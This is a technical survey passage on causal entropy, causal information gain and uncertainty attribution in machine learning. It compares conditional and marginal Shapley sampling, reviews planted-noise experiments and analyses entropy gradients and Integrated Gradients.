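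Simoes and colleagues define causal entropy as the average entropy of Y after someone sets X. Because people can choose which values to set and how often, the definition needs an intervention protocol, a probability r(x) for each setting:

H_c = Σ r(x) H(Y | do(X = x)).

Causal information gain is the original entropy minus this average, H(Y) − H_c. For shorts and advertising in the ice-cream shop, it is the same under every protocol.

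Their Proposition 1 states that if X has no effect on Y, the causal entropy equals the original entropy under any protocol. It follows (Proposition 2) that if the gain is nonzero under some protocol, X affects Y. The converse of each proposition is false, which contradicts the earlier claim by Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz, made without proof, that causation is equivalent to a nonzero gain.

The counterexample is the system described earlier, in which setting X flips the odds for Y without changing Y's entropy. A cause M and a noise term N are independent, and each equals 1 in, say, 10 percent of cases. If M is 0, X copies N and Y is the opposite of X. If M is 1, X is the opposite of N and Y copies X. Either way, Y is the opposite of N, so it equals 1 in 90 percent of cases. If someone sets X to 1, Y equals M, so it is 1 in 10 percent of cases. If someone sets X to 0, Y is the opposite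 of M, so it is 1 in 90 percent of cases. Y's entropy is 0.469 bits throughout, so the gain is zero under every protocol.

Confounding makes this possible. If X and Y have no common cause and the protocol uses each value as often as it naturally occurs, the causal information gain is the mutual information, which is zero only if those values of X make no difference to Y. With any other protocol, the gain can be zero even when X affects Y and there is no confounding. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019) give an example in which X has a 1 in 7 chance of being 1, and setting it to 1 raises the probability of Y from 20 to 80 percent. The entropy of Y is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 1.2 bits.

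A follow-up paper, *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024), shows that the gain can also be negative. In its example, Y is always 0 if X is 0 and is a fair coin toss if X is 1. X is 1 in 10 percent of cases, so Y is 1 in 5 percent and its entropy is 0.286 bits. (The paper's proof gives 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a yes/no quantity.) If an experimenter sets X to 0 and 1 equally often, Y's entropy averages 0.5 bits across the two settings, so the gain is −0.214 bits.

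Entropy rises here because the concavity argument requires the "before" distribution to be the average of the "after" distributions, with the same weights used to average their entropies, and it is not. The remedy is to compare with an onlooker who knows that someone is setting X at random but cannot see the result. That onlooker gives Y a probability of 25 percent, for an entropy of 0.811 bits, and learning the setting lowers this by 0.311 bits on average. The follow-up proves that causal entropy never exceeds the onlooker's entropy.

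Causal information gain also violates a rule that holds for ordinary information: if X affects Z only through Y, observing X cannot reveal more about Z than about Y. Suppose X is a fair coin. Heads makes Y red or green with equal probability, tails makes Y blue, and Z records only whether Y is blue. Setting the coin to heads lowers the entropy of Y by half a bit, from 1.5 to 1, but lowers the entropy of Z by a whole bit, from 1 to 0. If the coin is instead set to heads and tails equally often, the average gain is 1 bit for both Y and Z. A larger gain from one fixed setting therefore does not indicate a more direct effect.

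The follow-up also defines a conditional version of the gain. For example, a contrast agent improves MRI images, and its value is the uncertainty about the disease left after an ordinary scan minus the uncertainty left after a scan with the agent. A chain rule splits the gain for several outcomes into one term for each outcome, given the earlier ones.

### Information flow and causal influence

Two older measures start from KL divergence instead of a drop in entropy. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which a journal published in 2008, compare their approach to tracing a river by adding a dye that does not occur in it. Their information flow from X to Y is the mutual information between the two when someone sets X at random, using its natural frequencies p(x):

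I(X → Y) = Σ p(x) D(P(Y | do(x)) ‖ Σ p(x′) P(Y | do(x′))).

The average on the right is the onlooker's prediction, so the flow cannot be negative. It is zero only if every setting in use leads to the same distribution of Y. The flow is 0.33 bits in the counterexample to the two propositions, where the causal information gain is zero.

Ay and Polani give an example in which observation overstates one link and misses another. W is a fair bit, X and Y both copy it, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 otherwise. Observing X removes the whole bit of uncertainty about Y, but setting X removes none, because X does not affect Y. Without intervention, Z is always 0, so observing W reveals nothing about it. But if someone holds Y at a fixed value, W determines Z, and the information flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

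Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, instead measure the strength of a single causal arrow, objecting that information flow can miss an arrow that matters. Suppose X and Z are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Setting X leaves Y at 50/50, so the flow is zero, even though X determines Y once Z has a value. Holding Z fixed reveals the effect here, but if X is a copy of Z, holding Z fixed also fixes X, and the flow is zero again.

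Their remedy is to cut the arrow from X to Y. Y then receives a random value x′ with the same overall frequencies as X but independent of everything else. Causal influence is the KL divergence of the original distribution from the one after the cut:

C = Σ P(x, z) D(P(Y | x, z) ‖ Σ P(x′) P(Y | x′, z)).

It is 1 bit in both versions of the example.

Causal information gain measures how far a person could narrow down an outcome by setting X, while causal influence measures how much the system's behaviour depends on one connection. Schamberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contraceptive pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk, but the causal influence of the arrows taken together would still be positive.

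They also point out that such averages give little weight to rare causes. Winning the lottery greatly changes a person's spending, but if one person in ten million wins, knowing whether someone won provides, on average, less than 0.000003 bits of information about their spending. Their measure avoids this by reporting the divergence for each value separately.

Janzing and colleagues also distinguish cutting an arrow from ignoring it. To ignore X, one draws its value from P(x′ | z) instead of P(x′). The resulting divergence is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if X copies Z, even if X strongly affects Y. Analysts face the same choice when they hide one of a model's inputs. Conditional sampling corresponds to ignoring, and marginal sampling (often called independent or interventional sampling) corresponds to cutting.

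### An input the model never reads

Explaining a model is easier than explaining the weather in one respect, since an analyst can set every input and nothing else affects the output. But when some inputs are hidden, observing a visible input can give a different result from setting it, because the visible input may carry information about the hidden ones.

Suppose a model receives two bits, x₁ and x₂. It outputs x₁ with certainty and never uses x₂. In the data, x₁ is a fair coin toss and x₂ matches it 90 percent of the time, which makes x₂ a proxy for x₁. With both bits hidden, the averaged prediction is 50/50 and has 1 bit of entropy.

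An analyst now reveals x₂ and fills in x₁ by sampling. Conditional sampling makes x₁ match x₂ in 90 percent of draws, so the averaged prediction becomes 90/10 and the entropy falls by 0.53 bits. Marginal sampling still draws each of x₁'s two values with equal probability, so the prediction stays at 50/50 and x₂ gets no attribution.

| Sampling rule | x₁ first | x₂ first | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
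|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proxy gets this credit even when it is wrong. In the 10% of cases where the bits differ, x₂ points to the wrong output but still lowers the entropy by 0.53 bits. The KL game, which Watson and colleagues attribute to Jethani and colleagues, penalizes this error. When x₂ comes first, it scores −2.32 bits if the bits differ and 0.85 bits if they match. These scores also average 0.53 bits, so replacing entropy with a divergence does not remove the proxy's credit over the whole dataset. Changing the sampling rule or using a gradient does remove it. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients both give x₂ a score of zero, because changing x₂ never changes the output.

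### Faithful to the data or to the model

Researchers disagree about which sampling rule is right. Chen and colleagues trace the case against conditional sampling to two 2019 papers, by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi. Both papers object that conditional sampling credits inputs the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi turned the objection into an axiom called Dummy, which requires that an input that never changes the output score zero. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) supports marginal sampling on the ground that it is equivalent to the do-operator. The paper calls conditional sampling "fundamentally flawed" for correlated inputs because it treats correlation as causation.

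That verdict is right if the question is what drives the model's output, but too broad otherwise. In the proxy example, x₂ does predict the output, and sometimes that is what an analyst wants to know. If x₂ were a loan applicant's sex, which the lender had deliberately left out of the model, the 0.53 bits would show that the decisions still correlate with sex. Chen and colleagues suggest this use for conditional scores, though they add that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find the proxy.

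The argument against marginal sampling is that it can create unrealistic inputs. If it fills in a person's age regardless of the rest of the record, it will produce twenty-year-olds with thirty years of work experience. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal sampling can mislead when inputs depend strongly on one another, because the model's output for combinations absent from its training has little practical relevance. In the proxy example, the bits differ in half of the filled-in pairs but only a tenth of real ones, which is harmless only because the model ignores x₂.

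Conditional sampling can give a score of zero to inputs that a model relies on. Suppose an alarm sounds if two thermometers disagree, and in all the recorded data they agree, each reading "hot" half the time. Conditional sampling never produces a disagreement, so the output never varies and both thermometers score zero. Yet the alarm relies on both, since changing either reading alone would set it off.

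Marginal sampling can detect this reliance, but the result depends on how the hidden inputs are drawn. In the usual version, the analyst draws them all together from one real record. When both readings are hidden, they always agree, and the entropy is zero. When one is visible and the other is drawn separately, they disagree half the time, and the entropy is 1 bit. Revealing one reading therefore raises the entropy by 1 bit in every case, and revealing the other lowers it by 1 bit, so both Shapley values are zero. The starting prediction is again not the average of the later ones.

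Drawing each hidden input independently fixes this. The starting entropy is then 1 bit, and each thermometer gets a Shapley value of half a bit. Janzing and colleagues also draw replacement values independently when they cut several arrows at once, because if the values kept their dependence, cutting both arrows into a gate like this one would have no effect.

The drawback is that these scores depend entirely on inputs that never occurred. For an alarm that someone designed, those inputs matter most, but for a trained network they may be close to meaningless, because nothing in the training data determined how the network should respond to them.

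Conditional sampling also has a practical drawback, because the conditional averages are not straightforward to compute for a general model and dataset (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). Chen and colleagues found that even for a linear model with three inputs, estimates from a limited number of input subsets converged more slowly as the inputs became more correlated.

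Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Their loan and gene experiments, described earlier, favoured opposite rules. When they replaced the sparse model in the gene experiment with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal scores also spread the credit. This weakens the case for conditional sampling, because changing how the model is trained can partly achieve the same effect.

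*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to report both answers by separating the model's contribution from that of dependence between inputs. For the proxy, this separation would attribute all 0.27 bits to dependence and none to the model. This is more informative than either score alone, but an analyst would have to estimate both scores.

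Watson and colleagues leave the choice of rule for entropy scores to the user and advise caution whenever a model has to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs. They also compared several samplers in a simulation with four correlated, normally distributed inputs and known entropy scores. No sampler was best throughout, and most approached the correct scores as the sample grew. Samplers that modelled the dependence between inputs tended to do better when the correlation was strong. Estimating entropy scores is harder than estimating ordinary Shapley values because the analyst must first estimate how the variance of the outcome depends on the inputs.

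Neither rule shows what would happen if someone changed a quantity in the world instead of a number in the model's input. Suppose that in the proxy example x₁ records whether a room is warm. If x₂ is the switch of an unreliable heater, flipping it changes the temperature and therefore the model's output, with a causal information gain of 0.53 bits. If x₂ is the display of an unreliable thermometer, tampering with it changes neither the temperature nor the output, so the gain is zero. The data are identical in the two cases, so conditional sampling assigns x₂ 0.53 bits in both, while marginal sampling assigns it zero.

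## Experiments where the source of uncertainty is known

When two systems produce identical data, researchers cannot tell from the data which inputs an attribution method should credit. In a simulation they know, because they write the rules that generate the data. In a planted-source experiment, they make the noise in the outcome depend on chosen inputs, train a model, and check whether an attribution method singles out those inputs.

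These experiments test uncertainty attribution rather than information gain, so the correct answer is the set of inputs that control how noisy the outcome is. These may differ from the inputs that control its expected value.

### Five inputs for the mean and five for the noise

Watson and colleagues adapted a benchmark that Jerome Friedman introduced in 1991 for testing non-linear regression. It has ten independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The first five produce an intermediate quantity,

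Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise,

where the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Watson and colleagues rescaled Y to run from 0 to 1 and used the result, Ỹ, as the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome Z. The other five inputs set the mean of Z through the same formula:

Z = 10 sin(πX₆X₇) + 20(X₈ − 0.5)² + 10X₉ + 5X₁₀ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Ỹ²).

They trained an XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on 2,000 cases to predict Z. They then trained a second XGBoost model to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared error, and computed Shapley values for both. Because the noise is normal, the second model's Shapley values are proportional to entropy scores. The table gives the range of the middle 90 percent of each input's Shapley values, averaged over 50 repetitions.

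| Input | Affects | Scores in the mean model | Scores in the variance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Noise | −0.15 to 0.07 | −0.51 to 0.54 |
| X₂ | Noise | −0.14 to 0.13 | −0.41 to 0.59 |
| X₃ | Noise | −0.07 to 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.30 |
| X₄ | Noise | −0.09 to 0.10 | −0.48 to 1.03 |
| X₅ | Noise | −0.15 to 0.09 | −0.27 to 0.32 |
| X₆ | Mean | −4.31 to 2.20 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| X₇ | Mean | −4.50 to 2.27 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
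| X₈ | Mean | −1.28 to 2.29 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| X₉ | Mean | −4.59 to 4.13 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| X₁₀ | Mean | −1.89 to 1.93 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

Each set of scores identified its own five relevant inputs. In the mean model, the narrowest range among the five relevant inputs is more than 13 times as wide as the widest range among the others, compared with only about three times in the variance model. Noise is harder to learn than a mean because each case gives only one error, which includes the first model's own mistakes. Those mistakes can vary with X₆ to X₁₀, which may be why the scores for X₇ and X₉ are furthest from their correct value of zero.

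In a perfect mean model, the score of X₉ is 10(X₉ − 0.5), and the middle 90 percent of these scores runs from −4.5 to 4.5, close to the range in the table. The exact range for X₁₀ is −2.25 to 2.25, so the trained model somewhat underestimated that input's effect.

In the variance model, moving X₉ from 0 to 1 raises the expected value of Z by 10, which is at least ten times the standard deviation of the noise, yet the uncertainty attribution of X₉ stays close to zero. The same is true of all five inputs that determine the best guess of Z. An analyst who used uncertainty attributions to identify the inputs behind that prediction would therefore miss all five.

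Information gain would credit these inputs. If the other nine inputs are known and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, learning X₉ lowers the entropy of Z by about 2.4 bits, whatever value X₉ takes.

The two sets of inputs separate cleanly only when the outcome is a number whose mean and noise can vary separately. In a yes/no classifier, the predicted probability determines the entropy, so an input that never changes the probability cannot change the entropy either. Watson and colleagues saw this overlap in networks they trained to recognise handwritten digits. Pixels that raised the probability of the correct digit tended to lower epistemic uncertainty, and the pattern was clearer when a network chose between two digits than among ten.

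Watson and colleagues then made the Friedman task harder by deleting some of the input values at random. They increased the training set to 5,000 cases, retrained the variance model, and ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their scores. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a relevant input outranks an irrelevant one, so 0.5 means chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. With half the values missing, the AUC was 0.682, which corresponds to ordering about 17 of the 25 pairs of relevant and irrelevant inputs correctly. This is clearly better than chance, but not good enough to justify Watson and colleagues' word "reliably".

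They present the test as a guide to which missing values are worth paying to collect, but the ranking favours the wrong inputs if the buyer wants to predict Z. The term 10X₄ covers about a third of the range of Y, so learning X₄ might place the noise's standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.67. This reduces uncertainty by about 0.05 bits on average, compared with 2.4 bits for X₉. The ranking would suit a buyer who already had a good prediction and wanted to know how far to trust it.

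### Planted noise among 75 inputs

In the Friedman task, half of the inputs affect the noise. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) made these inputs harder to find. They generated 41,500 cases with 75 inputs, of which 70 affected only the mean of the outcome and five affected only the noise. The mean was a weighted sum of the 70 inputs. The standard deviation of the noise was the absolute value of a quadratic polynomial in the other five, plus a small error.

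Their method gives a neural network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². The network first learns to predict the mean. Training then continues with a loss that depends on both outputs,

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

where y is the true outcome. The second term penalises the network for large errors that it did not expect, and the first penalises it for predicting a large variance everywhere. An analyst can then apply any standard attribution method to the variance output. Iversen and colleagues tried Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

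They compared these with the existing method of Watson and colleagues, again using XGBoost, and with CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues published in 2021. CLUE searches for a similar case that the model is more certain about, and scores each input by how much it had to change.

The researchers averaged the absolute scores over three groups of 200 test cases: those with the highest predicted uncertainty, a random selection, and those with the lowest. Each table cell gives the percentage of the five top-ranked inputs that were planted noise sources, then the percentage of all credit that went to those sources. Both would be about 7 percent if credit were unrelated to which inputs were the planted sources.

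| Method | Most uncertain cases | Random cases | Least uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the variance output | 100 / 54 | 100 / 54 | 100 / 62 |
| Relevance propagation from the variance output | 100 / 48 | 97 / 47 | 100 / 23 |
| Integrated Gradients of the variance output | 100 / 51 | 100 / 44 | 98 / 19 |
| Watson and colleagues' method | 60 / 11 | 55 / 10 | 58 / 11 |
| CLUE | 85 / 8 | 5 / 7 | 2 / 6 |

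All three attributions of the variance output ranked the planted inputs almost perfectly, but even the best of them assigned 38 to 46 percent of its attribution to inputs that had no effect on the noise. CLUE did well on uncertain cases but failed on the others, probably because when the model is already certain about a case, it can't be much more certain about a neighbouring one.

The weak result for Watson and colleagues' method is harder to interpret because the comparison changes both the model and the attribution method. Decision trees approximate a weighted sum of 70 inputs poorly, and the second model would fit the resulting errors as if they were noise.

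These planted sources were also strong. In the formulas that Iversen and colleagues used, the planted noise accounts for about 60 percent of the outcome's variance, averaged over the possible coefficients. Success with sources this strong is little evidence of how well the methods would detect a weak one.

Results for single cases were weaker than the averages. With the polynomial noise, an average of 70 percent of the five top-ranked inputs were planted sources with Shapley values, 41 percent with relevance propagation and 38 percent with Integrated Gradients. Some of these misses may not be mistakes, because the scoring counted a planted input as relevant even if its value in that case neither raised nor lowered the noise relative to the average, which makes its correct score zero.

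Iversen and colleagues repeated the test on three real datasets: 1,599 red wines, 13,750 cases from the Ailerons regression benchmark, and 21,790 law students. They added five new inputs to each dataset and made the noise in the outcome depend on them. In one version, the noise's standard deviation was the absolute value of the five inputs' sum. In the other, it followed the polynomial, and the researchers copied every training case 50 times with fresh noise to give the models more to learn from.

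Shapley values of the variance output found between 85 and 93 percent of the planted inputs in single cases. With the simple noise, Watson and colleagues' method found 41 percent on the wine data, 52 percent on Ailerons and 79 percent on the student data. With the complicated noise and the enlarged training sets, it found 72, 88 and 92 percent. The complicated noise should have been harder to learn, so a shortage of training data probably explains much of the method's weaker performance with the simple noise.

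### One digit for the mean and one for the noise

For a test on images, Iversen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits, one white and one grey, in different corners of an otherwise empty picture. They drew each picture's label at random from a normal distribution with the white digit as its mean and the grey digit as its standard deviation. A picture with a white 7 and a grey 2 would usually have a label between 5 and 9. They created 500,000 such pictures and trained a network with separate parts for predicting the mean and the variance. Both parts received the whole picture, so the variance part had to learn to ignore the white digit.

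| Method | Credit on the white digit (mean) | Credit on the grey digit (noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation from the mean output | 96% | 4% |
| Relevance propagation from the variance output | 3% | 94% |
| Shapley values of the variance output | 13% | 54% |
| Integrated Gradients of the variance output | 62% | 38% |
| Watson and colleagues' method | 18% | 55% |
| CLUE | 27% | 43% |

The first two rows reproduce the Friedman result with images. The digit that determines the best guess receives 96 percent of the credit for the mean and 3 percent for the variance.

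The other rows show how much the results depend on the attribution method. Integrated Gradients assigned most of its attribution to the wrong digit when explaining the same variance output that relevance propagation explained almost perfectly. Iversen and colleagues link this to earlier findings that Integrated Gradients tends to highlight isolated pixels in images instead of the patterns behind a prediction. On the data with 75 inputs, the ranking changed and Shapley values did best. An attribution method's weaknesses remain when it explains uncertainty instead of the prediction, and a method that recovers planted sources in tabular data may fail on images.

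### Disturbed and unfamiliar inputs

A researcher can also introduce uncertainty after training, by corrupting an input that was clean when the model learned to use it. Watson and colleagues did this with four standard classification datasets (BreastCancer, Diabetes, Ionosphere and Sonar). They trained a 50-tree XGBoost classifier on 80 percent of each dataset. In the remaining 20 percent, they added a small amount of normally distributed noise to one randomly chosen input. The noisy values rarely fell outside the range seen in training.

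The classifiers became less certain, and the disturbed input received large scores in all four datasets. Some of these scores were positive and others negative, so an analyst looking for a faulty instrument should consider the size of the scores and not only search for inputs that raise entropy. The test involved one disturbed input per dataset, and Watson and colleagues present the results as plots without a detection rate, so it shows that the method can find a disturbed input but not how often it would.

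Unlike the Friedman experiment, this test gives evidence about which inputs the model relies on. Disturbing an input that the trees never use cannot change their output, so that input scores zero, and a large score means that the model uses the input. A small score is less informative, because noise that flips a prediction from 95/5 to 5/95 leaves its entropy unchanged.

A related problem is epistemic uncertainty about values from outside the training range. *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty* (Brown and Talbert, 2022) applies common attribution methods to the epistemic uncertainty of deep neural networks. Schiller and colleagues group this work with tests for a shift away from the training data.

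Such tests assume that models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Suppose two models learned from patients aged 20 to 60, and both predict 90/10 for a patient aged 40. For an otherwise identical patient aged 95, one still predicts 90/10 and the other predicts 10/90. Epistemic uncertainty rises from zero, and age should receive the credit because resetting it to 40 removes the disagreement. But if both models happened to predict 90/10 for the older patient too, epistemic uncertainty would stay at zero and age would receive no credit, even though 95 is just as unfamiliar.

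Schiller and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bley and colleagues used their attributions to identify inputs that were under-represented in the training data. When they retrained the model on a more complete dataset, its uncertainty fell. This goes further than recovering a known source because it tests whether the attributions help reduce the uncertainty. But more training data tends to reduce epistemic uncertainty anyway, so a convincing test would compare this result with retraining on an equal amount of data chosen without the attributions.

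### Forecasts with known and unknown structure

In the simulated forecaster that Koenen and colleagues built, the input that set only the means scored exactly zero, similar to the near-zero scores in the Friedman experiment. The input that set only the variances had a larger effect on each successive output, and its scores for the separate outputs increased in the same way. The input that affected both variances and correlations also scored highly on the separate outputs.

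Koenen and colleagues used the simulated process as the model and calculated its entropies from exact formulas. With no training or estimation involved, the experiment tests whether their definitions distinguish the four inputs' roles. It does not test whether a trained forecaster would learn those roles from data, though Iversen and colleagues' experiments come closer to doing so. Koenen and colleagues illustrate the result with a single case in which the outputs were strongly correlated.

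Koenen and colleagues' electricity forecasts had no planted source of uncertainty, but for one of the two models, DeepAR, they had a reference for the entropy estimates. DeepAR forecasts one step at a time, and each step is a normal distribution with a known formula. They could therefore compare estimates based on those formulas with estimates from two methods that use only sampled forecasts. One assumes a simple form of dependence between the time steps, and the other uses the distances between neighbouring samples.

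For each of 100 starting points, they summed the absolute scores for the dependence between time steps, then divided that sum by the total of those scores and the absolute scores for the joint entropy. On DeepAR, both sampling methods closely matched the reference. The two methods disagreed on the other model, Chronos, and there was no such reference to show which was closer.

DeepAR's forecasts are nearly normal, which suits both sampling methods, so their success there was poor evidence of how they would perform on Chronos. The two models' mean absolute errors, 0.127 and 0.130, were also too close to indicate that the methods would perform differently. Koenen and colleagues add that some apparent dependence between time steps can come from the procedure that draws the samples rather than from the forecasting model.

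### Noise that nobody planted

When the source of uncertainty is unknown, researchers often judge an attribution by whether it looks reasonable, but a wrong attribution can look reasonable too. Watson and colleagues trained a network to tell 4s from 9s and found that the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty. They also traced a language model's uncertainty in classifying a film review to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". Koenen and colleagues found that low humidity at 6 a.m. made a model's forecast of bicycle rentals more certain for almost every daytime block of one working day. All three explanations are plausible, but low humidity, for example, might stand in for settled weather, which none of the model's inputs measures directly.

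Planted sources also tend to be simpler than natural ones. Iversen and colleagues expect that in real data many inputs affect both the mean and the noise, but they used separate inputs for each to make the correct answer unambiguous. They acknowledge that real noise may follow much more complicated patterns than theirs. Their planted inputs were also independent of the others, whereas a real source of noise is usually correlated with other inputs, which could receive some of its attribution.

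Iversen and colleagues also ran a check that needs no planted source. A useful variance estimate should be high when the model's error is large, so they measured the correlation between the two. They then added random noise to the three inputs with the highest average scores and measured the correlation again. If those inputs drive the variance estimate, the correlation should fall.

With Shapley values of the variance output, it fell by 0.17 on the unaltered Ailerons data and by 0.16 on the synthetic data. On the unaltered wine data, it did not fall appreciably with any of the five methods, even though Shapley values had found 85 to 90 percent of the noise sources that the researchers planted in the wine data. A method can therefore recover planted noise sources in a dataset without explaining the uncertainty that the dataset already contained. Iversen and colleagues blame the small number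 of wines. Another possibility is that the natural noise in wine ratings depends little on the measured inputs, which would leave little for the methods to find.

The fall on Ailerons shows that the model's variance estimate relies on the three disturbed inputs. It does not show that they make the outcome noisier, because an input merely correlated with the true source of the noise would pass the same test if the model had learned to use it.

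## Tests on trained networks against gradient and perturbation methods

Researchers don't know in advance which inputs a network trained on real data relies on or which ones make it uncertain, so they compare attribution methods indirectly, usually by removing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how the output changes. Most of these comparisons concern uncertainty attribution, and many of the methods use gradients. The gradient of entropy has a weakness that the gradient of a class's probability does not.

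### The gradient of entropy

A classifier usually ends by computing one score z_k for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Raising one score changes every probability:

∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j(δ_jk − p_k),

where δ_jk is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. With entropy in nats, the derivative of H with respect to p_j is −(ln p_j + 1). The chain rule combines the two:

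∂H/∂z_k = −Σ_j (ln p_j + 1) p_j(δ_jk − p_k)

= −p_k(ln p_k + 1) + p_k(1 − H)

= −p_k(ln p_k + H).

The second line follows because the probabilities sum to 1 and Σ p_j ln p_j = −H. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the same formula to study how entropy changes while a language model trains. *STARE* (2026) rewrites it as p_k(s_k − H), where s_k = −ln p_k is the surprisal of class k. Entropy is the average surprisal, so raising a class's score increases entropy if the class's surprisal is above average and decreases it if it is below.

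The gradient is zero for a uniform prediction because every class's surprisal equals the average. It also shrinks toward zero as a prediction approaches certainty, because the leading class's surprisal and the entropy both go to zero, and the other classes' probabilities fall faster than their surprisals grow. The table shows both slopes for a yes/no prediction as the score for "yes" rises.

| Prediction (yes/no) | Slope of the probability of "yes" | Slope of entropy (nats) |
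|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.240 | −0.097 |
| 82/18 | 0.148 | −0.224 |
| 90/10 | 0.090 | −0.198 |
| 99/1 | 0.010 | −0.045 |
| 99.9/0.1 | 0.001 | −0.007 |

With two classes, the gradient of entropy is the gradient of the probability multiplied by minus the log-odds. This multiplier is the same for every input in a given prediction, so the two gradients give the same ranking of inputs by absolute size, except at exactly 50/50, where the entropy gradient is zero for every input. For a yes/no classifier, the plain entropy gradient therefore cannot reveal an important input that the plain probability gradient would miss.

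With more classes, the rankings can differ, and entropy's ranking is not always the better one. If the probabilities are [0.495, 0.495, 0.01], the entropy gradient is −0.019 for each leading class score and 0.039 for the third. An input that raises one leading score and lowers the other equally has an entropy gradient of zero, even though it determines which class is predicted. An input that affects only the unlikely third class gets a larger attribution.

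*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that the entropy gradient near a uniform prediction can round to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. More precise arithmetic would fix the rounding, but the gradient would still be tiny.

### Path methods and a modified backward pass

Integrated Gradients partly avoids this problem, as an earlier example showed. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) applied Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME to entropy. In a photograph that a classifier could not confidently label as a cat or a dog, Integrated Gradients marked a leash and a human hand as sources of the uncertainty.

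The scores add up to the predictive entropy for the image minus that for the baseline, so the choice of baseline is critical. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero because they do not differ from it. The straight path from the baseline to the image also passes through faded images unlike anything in the training data.

Perez and colleagues replaced the black image with a similar image that the classifier assigns to the same class with almost no uncertainty. They found this image with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them. Their full method also keeps the path between the two images realistic by moving from the code of the low-uncertainty image to the code of the original and decoding each step into an image. It adds up the entropy gradients along the way.

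The tests used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and celebrity faces, and blurred each image starting with the pixels that had contributed most to the uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of entropy that blurring had removed early in the process, 5 percent of the way along a scale of image information for digits and clothing and 10 percent for faces.

| Method and baseline | Digits | Clothing | Smiling or not | Bags under eyes or not |
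|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, plain baseline | 50.8 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 63.1 | 21.7 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, clear image of the same class | 87.2 | 43.1 | 21.5 | 17.9 |
| Full method with generated path | 86.6 | 38.6 | 38.9 | 23.3 |
| Shapley values, standard baseline | 31.9 | 22.2 | – | – |
| Shapley values, clear image of the same class | 68.3 | 30.2 | – | – |

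On digits, changing the baseline improved Integrated Gradients by 36 points, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values differed by 19 points with the original baselines. The generated path did not improve results on the small greyscale images but nearly doubled the result for smiles. An analyst who reports only the name of the attribution method therefore leaves out the baseline and path, which can matter at least as much.

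The clear baseline also limits the scores to explaining why a prediction is uncertain, not why the classifier chose a particular class. If the classifier is already certain about an image, the search for a similar image with low entropy changes almost nothing, so every pixel scores close to zero, even pixels the classifier may rely on heavily.

The inputs that explain a prediction sometimes also explain its uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to a network that corrects gyroscope readings and outputs both a correction and a variance. For both outputs, the method assigned the most credit to the y-axis gyroscope and almost none to the star tracker. The planted-noise experiments gave the opposite result because they deliberately used different inputs to drive the prediction and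 the uncertainty. An analyst has to compute both attributions to find out which case applies.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023) avoid the vanishing gradient in another way in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. They found that ordinary gradients of uncertainty often produced scattered maps that were hard to interpret. Their method, UA-Backprop, first divides the uncertainty among the classes. If the target is total entropy, class k's share is −p_k ln p_k. The method then passes these shares back to the class scores, using proportions that it rescales to sum to one so that none can vanish. Finally, it divides each score's share among the pixels according to how strongly they affect that score.

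The pixel scores therefore always add up to the full uncertainty, but this is because the method rescales them, and it is not evidence that the right pixels received credit. A pixel that raised every class score equally would receive credit in the last step, even though softmax would leave the probabilities unchanged. All the scores are also positive by design, so the method cannot identify pixels that made the network more certain. Its practical advantage is speed, as it took 0.46 seconds for a small colour photograph, compared with 4.06 seconds for Blur IG, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image, and 18.43 seconds for CLUE, which searches for a similar but more certain case.

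### Disagreement across an ensemble

The gradient of an ensemble's variance can also miss differences in how the networks use an input. If the networks all make the same prediction for a case, the variance is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, even if changing that input would affect their predictions very differently.

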